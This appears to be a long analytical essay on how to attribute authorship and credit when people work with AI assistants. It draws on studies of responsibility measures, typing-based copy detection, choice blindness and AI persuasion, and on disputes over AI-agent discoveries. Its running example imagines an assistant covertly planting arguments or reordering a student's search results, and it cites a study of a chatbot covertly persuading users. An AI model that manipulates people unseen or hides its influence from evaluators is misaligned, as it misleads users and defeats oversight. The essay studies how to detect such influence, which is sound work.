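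Mahale therefore keeps the later steps' randomness unchanged, which makes the effect of the useless steps exactly zero. But on about one run in ten, step 3 reverses step 1's value. Step 1 then also has zero effect, because the outcome is 1/2 whether step 1 is 0 or 1. Step 1 still has a direct effect of 0.25 on those runs, which the investigator can measure by holding step 3's value fixed.

Similarly, half of a student's mark might depend directly on her argument and half on the assistant's edits, which usually build on it. If the edits work against her argument on one occasion, a worse argument would have earned the same mark, so a test based on the total effect would show that her choice of argument made no difference.

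Mahale chose equal weights because they are the worst case. With the other weights tested, the effect of step 1 was never exactly zero. The example therefore proves that an effect of zero doesn't establish that a step did nothing, but it doesn't show how often such zeros occur in real systems. Mahale doesn't know that rate because there was no live system to test.

Methods can also differ in what they measure. An existing rule picks the last step with a measurable effect, which is roughly where the outcome became inevitable. In 60 runs, it always picked step 3, while Mahale's measure picked step 1 in 52 of them. For the essay, the existing rule might pick the final edit, and Mahale's measure might pick the student's choice of thesis.

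### What restores the inference

The two-worlds proof assumes only that both worlds are possible and produce the same logs equally often. Each remedy below is meant to make that assumption false.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Main cost | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold help at random | The switch works and the assistant can't get round it | Some students go without help | Averages |
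| Close the channels | The evaluator knows all of them | Useful help disappears too | Single cases |
| Fix and disclose the policy | The disclosed policy is the one in use, and the evaluator can work out what it implies | No unannounced improvements | Probabilities, and single cases if the policy rules out hidden help |
| Keep replayable records | The records include the randomness and the exact software | Storage and computing | Single cases for the assistant's steps, but not for the student's |

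Suppose an evaluator withholds an assistant's help from 100 of 200 students, chosen at random. Of the 100 students with help, 50 write good essays, compared with 30 of the 100 without it. Because help was assigned at random, we can infer that it raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on average. Of the 50 good essays written with help, between 20 and 50 would not have been good without it. If help never hurts anyone, the number is exactly 20.

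The random choice matters because an assistant that picks whom to help may favour weak students, making its help look useless or harmful. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a paper about robots that predict the results of their actions, states more generally that if something unrecorded influences both an action and its result, comparing results gives the wrong effect. Randomizing the action or recording the missing influence can correct this. The paper also shows that such data determine the average effect of switching actions but not the effect in any single case.

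An average is enough for some purposes. A school choosing between two assistants is comparing policies, so it needs to know only how often each one takes over students' work.

*Closing channels.* A student who writes her essay by hand in a room without computers can't receive hidden help from the assistant while she writes. This rules out the second world, so the teacher can settle the matter for that student. However, the assistant may have planted the argument the week before, and she may be remembering it.

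Narrowing a channel is less reliable than closing it. If the assistant can only choose which of 1,024 articles appears first in the search results, it has 10 bits of influence, which is far too little to transmit an essay but enough to choose the writer's thesis.

*Fixing and disclosing the policy.* Emmons and colleagues prove that someone who knows the assistant's policy and how the world responds to it can form calibrated beliefs, even if the assistant interferes with what that person sees. Suppose 50 of 100 students find their own argument and, under the disclosed policy, the assistant plants one for 10 of the others. The teacher should then assign each of the 60 arguments a 1/6 probability of having been planted. This will be right on average, but the teacher still won't know which 10 were planted. If the disclosed policy rules out planting, and the assistant follows it, the probability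 is zero for every student.

If the policy changes over time, it is enough to know how it started and the rule by which it changes. Disclosure can also correct the incentive in RLHF. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly would judge it by its true average return, though they call this case unrealistic. It is certainly unrealistic for a large neural network. Publishing the network's parameters would formally disclose its policy, but nobody could tell from them what the assistant will do for a particular student. Students could also exploit a policy they understand, for instance by handing in a poor draft if they know it triggers a rewrite.

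An investigator who has the right records can rerun the assistant from any day with a different draft. Mahale's list of required records includes the order of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and the source of each random choice. Recording the randomness takes no extra effort if the designer plans for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. The most demanding item to record is the full set of probabilities from which the model drew each piece of text.

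Setting a language model to always choose the likeliest text doesn't guarantee an exact replay. Mahale cites a test in which a model with this setting gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, because server load affected its calculations. An investigator also can't safely rerun a step that sends an email or spends money. The law doesn't yet require records of the original run. By Mahale's account, the European Union has postponed its logging rules for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and those rules specify minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification.

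An investigator can replay the assistant with a different draft to find out what it would have done, but no one can replay the student to find out what she would have written if a different article had come up first. This hardly matters if the records show that the assistant only corrected commas. But if they show that it moved one article to the top of her search results, the teacher knows exactly what the assistant did and still has to judge whether the student would have found the argument herself.

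## What records and testimony about human work show

A log can't prove that a student found her argument herself if hidden help could have produced the same log. A teacher may still want a good estimate. Researchers have tried to calculate people's share in joint decisions and to recognize copying from typing rhythm. The teacher can also ask the student.

### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of a joint result the automation leaves open. Let Z be the result and Y everything the automation contributed. The person's share is

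share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the *entropy* of Z, the average uncertainty about the result in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. The share is 0 if the automation's output determines the result, and 1 if the two are independent.

Suppose the assistant recommends keeping or cutting each paragraph in a large number of drafts, and the students decide. It recommends each option half the time, and the students follow either recommendation 90 per cent of the time. They then keep half of all paragraphs, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

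−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The students' share is therefore 47 per cent, although they overruled the assistant only one time in ten. If they had overruled it one time in a hundred, their share would be 8 per cent.

The formula for this share measures how far the result varies independently of the automation, which isn't quite the same as who caused it. Students who ignored the assistant and tossed a coin for each paragraph would have a share of 100 per cent, while students who decided before seeing the recommendations, and happened to agree with all of them, would have a share of 0.

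Hidden help also distorts the calculated share, because Y has to include everything the automation did. Suppose the assistant also reordered the students' search results, and this fully explains which recommendations they overruled. The assistant's open and covert actions then determine every decision, so the students' true share is 0. An evaluator who knows only about the recommendations will still calculate 47 per cent and credit the students with the assistant's covert work.

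Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, while an operator makes the final decision to fire. They assume that the operator uses the system's advice rationally and weighs mistakes the way its designers did. If, by a standard statistical measure, the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from harmless objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. They conclude that putting a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human contributes much.

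### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the formula's predictions with what people did. Sixty students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. The students also saw a red or green signal from an imperfect classification system. For half of them, the lengths overlapped so much that they could judge only poorly from length alone. Each student made 100 decisions with a weak system and 100 with a strong one, then rated their own contribution with each.

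| Participant | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor judge | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good judge | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judge | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was far off only for poor judges with a strong system, who trusted their own judgment too much. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and always follow the signal. Part of their share therefore came from making the results worse, so a large share does not necessarily mean that a person improved the results.

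The participants' ratings put the four cases in the same order as the measured shares, which gives some support for relying on testimony. But the strongest influence on the ratings that Douer and Meyer could identify was how good the system had seemed, and what the participants had actually contributed mattered less. A student can't form an impression of help she never noticed, so I expect her to judge her contribution less accurately when help is hidden than these participants did with a visible red or green signal.

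### Shares in a single case

These shares are averages over many decisions made under stable conditions. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) explain that such an average can't be computed for a single past event. They propose instead comparing the beliefs behind a person's decision with the beliefs her own information alone would support and those the system's information alone would support. The closer her beliefs are to those supported by the system's information, the smaller her share. A separate score measures how reasonable her action was, given what she knew.

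To use this measure for a student who read a planted article, the teacher would have to work out what the student would have believed without the article, which is what the teacher wanted to use the measure to find out.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build the comparison with a human working alone into their definition. They are concerned with blame for bad outcomes. Giving part of a decision to an AI system is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely:

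blame = max(0, P(bad outcome with the AI system) − P(bad outcome with a human alone))

They then reduce the blame if the AI system also makes decisions cheaper. An error is *avoidable* if the human alone would not have made it, and *inevitable* otherwise.

In Qi and colleagues' test on chest X-rays, a weak model looked for pneumonia and referred the cases it was unsure about to a "doctor". The combined system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and the model had referred only 2 of the inevitable ones. Qi and colleagues hold the model and the designers of the hand-over rule responsible for the other 83 as well, although asking the doctor would have changed nothing. They argue that a responsible system should always consider asking, so their verdicts depend on a standard of conduct as well as on causes.

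The doctor in this test was a stronger neural network, so the researchers could find out what it would have said about every image. A teacher can't run a copy of the student without the assistant to see what the student would have done. Credit also can't be assigned by reversing the rule for blame, because the student would then get no credit for a good draft that the guarantor was ready to replace.

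### Composing and copying

Typing records can provide evidence about one student and one essay. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, March 2026) starts from the observation that people have to stop and think when they compose, but mostly don't when they copy. Condrey ranks the parts of a text by difficulty, for instance by how surprising each word is in context, and ranks the pauses before them by length. The correlation between the two rankings would be 0 if pauses were unrelated to difficulty, and 1 if harder text always followed a longer pause. It was between 0.35 and 0.55 when people composed and below 0.15 when they copied.

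This measure compares a writer's pauses with one another, so a slow typist can show the same pattern as a fast one. The figures for composing and copying come from different datasets, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the people or the tasks. Condrey also trained a classifier on seven features of typing and tested it on essays by 4,971 writers. Given one record of composing and one of something else, it would rank them correctly about 83 per cent of the time, which is much better than chance but far too unreliable to justify an accusation. Condrey warns that people who write in a second language, have a motor impairment or use a screen reader may produce misleading records.

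Condrey works for Writerslogic, a firm in this field, but several other researchers have found the same difference. In the peer-reviewed study *Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics*, Trezise, Ryan and colleagues (2019) asked 62 university students to write freely, to copy out a text they had not written, and to copy out an essay of their own. Typing speed and the pattern of bursts distinguished free writing from both kinds of copying.

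*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) summarizes work at the test maker ETS, which employs Hao and Fauss. Classifiers there recognized copying with over 95 per cent accuracy in a controlled experiment and inauthentic texts with over 90 per cent accuracy in large-scale tests. Typing also helps to identify the typist. When ETS researchers tested whether two essays came from the same person, they could set the threshold so that false matches and missed matches each occurred 4.7 per cent of the time.

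### Ordinary help leaves a weaker trace

Recognizing AI assistance in general is harder than recognizing copying. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), an IEEE biometrics conference paper, tested a detector designed to distinguish unaided from assisted writing. It was right 75 to 86 per cent of the time when the researchers tailored it to specific conditions, and 52 to 81 per cent of the time when they didn't.

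Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, distinguish using AI suggestions from handing over the whole task. They analysed 1,447 recorded sessions in which people wrote stories or essays and could accept suggestions from GPT-3. They found no public records of people pasting in an entire AI text and lightly editing it, so they simulated 400 such sessions.

Their classifier detected the simulated pasting almost perfectly and mistook only one of the 1,447 real sessions for it. It was much worse at distinguishing people who had accepted several suggestions from people who had accepted few or none. Davalos and Zhang consider this appropriate, since students who use AI in permitted ways shouldn't be flagged. But a teacher who wants to know how much of the work a student did would need that distinction.

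The near-perfect result is also partly a product of the simulation, as they acknowledge, because they built the sudden arrival of text into it. A simpler rule, based only on the largest burst of text, caught 97 per cent of the simulated cases and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of the real sessions. If one essay in a hundred involves wholesale pasting, the probability that a flagged essay does is

(0.01 × 0.97) / (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.017) ≈ 0.37

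Most flagged students would then be innocent. They might, for example, have written the essay in another program or dictated it. Davalos and Zhang say that a flag can start a conversation with a student but can never establish misconduct.

They also followed what happened to AI text after people accepted it. Writers deleted 7.2 per cent of the characters that came from the AI and 9.6 per cent of those they had typed themselves, so nearly all the AI text stayed. In a separate dataset, only 13.7 per cent of the autocomplete suggestions that programmers accepted stayed fully intact. One explanation is that programmers have to check code because it must run, while nothing comparable forces writers to check a sentence about 1914. But the two datasets also differ in the people, the length of the suggestions and how the researchers measured survival.

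### A typing record does not show where the ideas came from

Even a perfectly reliable typing test would show only whether a student copied the text while typing, not whether someone else wrote it. Trezise and colleagues had students copy out their own essays. The record correctly shows copying, although every idea in the essay is the student's own. A student who drafts on paper and types up the result later would produce the same kind of record.

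The opposite case is the planted argument. A student who adopts it and explains it in her own words is still composing. She looks for the right phrase, pauses before difficult sentences and rewrites the ones that don't work. Her typing record is genuine and shows that she turned ideas into prose, but it doesn't show how she came to have the ideas.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the assignment. If the school wants the student to practice writing clear paragraphs, a record of composing is good evidence that she did, but if it wants her to work out her own explanation of the war, the record doesn't settle whether she did so.

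### Explaining a choice one did not make

The teacher could ask the student where her argument came from. Even an honest answer may be wrong, and experiments on *choice blindness* suggest how. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13 per cent of these rounds, or at most 26 per cent counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something. Many of those who didn't notice gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

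Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. Their trick questionnaire reversed some of the participants' answers after they had filled it in. Sixty-nine per cent of them missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked.

These were quick judgements with nothing at stake, and a student who has worked on an essay for two weeks would surely notice if someone reversed its thesis. But the experiments show that people can give fluent and sincere reasons for a choice they did not make. So if the student defends her argument well in an oral examination, the examiner learns that she understands it and perhaps believes it, but cannot tell whether the assistant planted it.

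### Influence that people do not notice

Writing assistants can also change people's views as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Both their texts and their answers in a later survey moved towards that side.

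Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments on other public issues, with 2,582 people in total. Participants' views again moved towards those in the assistant's suggestions, and most participants noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. Telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not undo the shift. Their views shifted more than those of people who read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so taking part in the writing seems to matter.

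Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran a much longer experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

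These results may be compatible. In the covert condition, the chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, whereas the writing assistants made suggestions about the question people were writing on. The student's situation is closer to the writing experiments, since she spends two weeks on one subject and may have had no opinion about it before.

I think the eight-week result should still make us less worried about assistants that quietly change people's political views. It is also good for evaluators, because the most effective persuasion happened in the open, where a chat log would record it. It is less reassuring about authorship, because a student may not have an opinion for the assistant to overcome, and the assistant may be able to take over her essay's central idea just by being the first to offer her one.

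### Feeling that a text is one's own

People feel less ownership of their writing when AI helps with it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, a business proposal with sentence-by-sentence suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a writing coach called Emma. On a 7-point scale, felt ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the letter. Everybody wrote the email unaided, so part of the difference may come from the kind of text, since people may feel more attached to an email than to a business proposal.

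The comparison between participants is more informative. For half of them, the assistant imitated the style of a sample of their earlier writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, even though the proportion of AI text in their drafts was about 5 percentage points higher than in the other participants' drafts. Training an assistant to maximize users' sense of ownership might therefore produce one that is very good at imitating their style.

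People may also withhold what they know about who wrote a text. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2024), Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people tended not to think they had authored AI-generated text, yet refrained from publicly declaring that an AI had written it. Personalizing the text did not change this pattern, but having more influence over the text increased people's sense of ownership.

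A teacher will therefore probably learn more from specific questions than from asking whether the essay is the student's own. The student may not know what influenced her, but she may well remember where she first read about railway timetables. The teacher can compare that answer with the student's notes or, if the school has kept it, her search history.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

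Scientists and mathematicians now face the same questions about their work. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

*"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) describes the dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

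A computer has verified that the proof is correct, but this doesn't establish where the method came from. The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, since someone can hear about a method without seeing the work. Even a brief remark that an approach looks promising could save a research team a lot of searching.

Several records would help to decide the matter:

- *Dated drafts by Buckmaster and Alpöge.* These would establish what there was to hear about, and when.
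- *OpenAI's internal messages from before the run.* They might show whether anyone at the company had heard of the method, though they would miss a remark made over coffee.
- *The agents' instructions and full logs.* If the instructions named the method, the next question would be who put it there. If the agents arrived at it after trying other approaches, with no hint from staff, that would support OpenAI.
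- *Training records for the model.* They would show whether Buckmaster's prompts were in the data.

OpenAI could also rerun the agents many times with any suspected hint removed. If they usually found the method anyway, the hint was probably unnecessary. It could still have led them to the method in the original run, just as a student's draft can lead to a good essay that she would have written without it.

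In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. This makes it more credible that they had a productive approach of their own, but a later proof can't show how far they had got by September.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

Anthropic announced, in the same month as its rival's proof, that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate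 copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026). If so, the Copenhagen team's chats did not contribute to the discovery through training or through the biology team. Mestre's point about guidance remains unresolved, because Anthropic's staff could have steered the agents using only their own expertise.

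To rule out a leak, an investigator would need a list of the data that went into the model and a log of everyone who opened the Copenhagen transcripts. Finding out how much people guided the search would require the agents' original instructions, every change that staff made during the 21 hours, and any earlier searches that Anthropic ran and discarded. The discarded searches matter because choosing one promising run out of many is a human contribution that the successful run's log would not record.

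The similarity of the two findings is weak evidence by itself, because two teams searching the same databases for similar patterns could have found the same enzymes independently. Details that the databases don't explain would be stronger evidence, such as an unusual choice of search criteria that appears in both the Copenhagen chats and the agents' instructions. Anthropic holds most of the relevant records, so an outside investigator would need its cooperation and the Copenhagen team's permission to read their chats.
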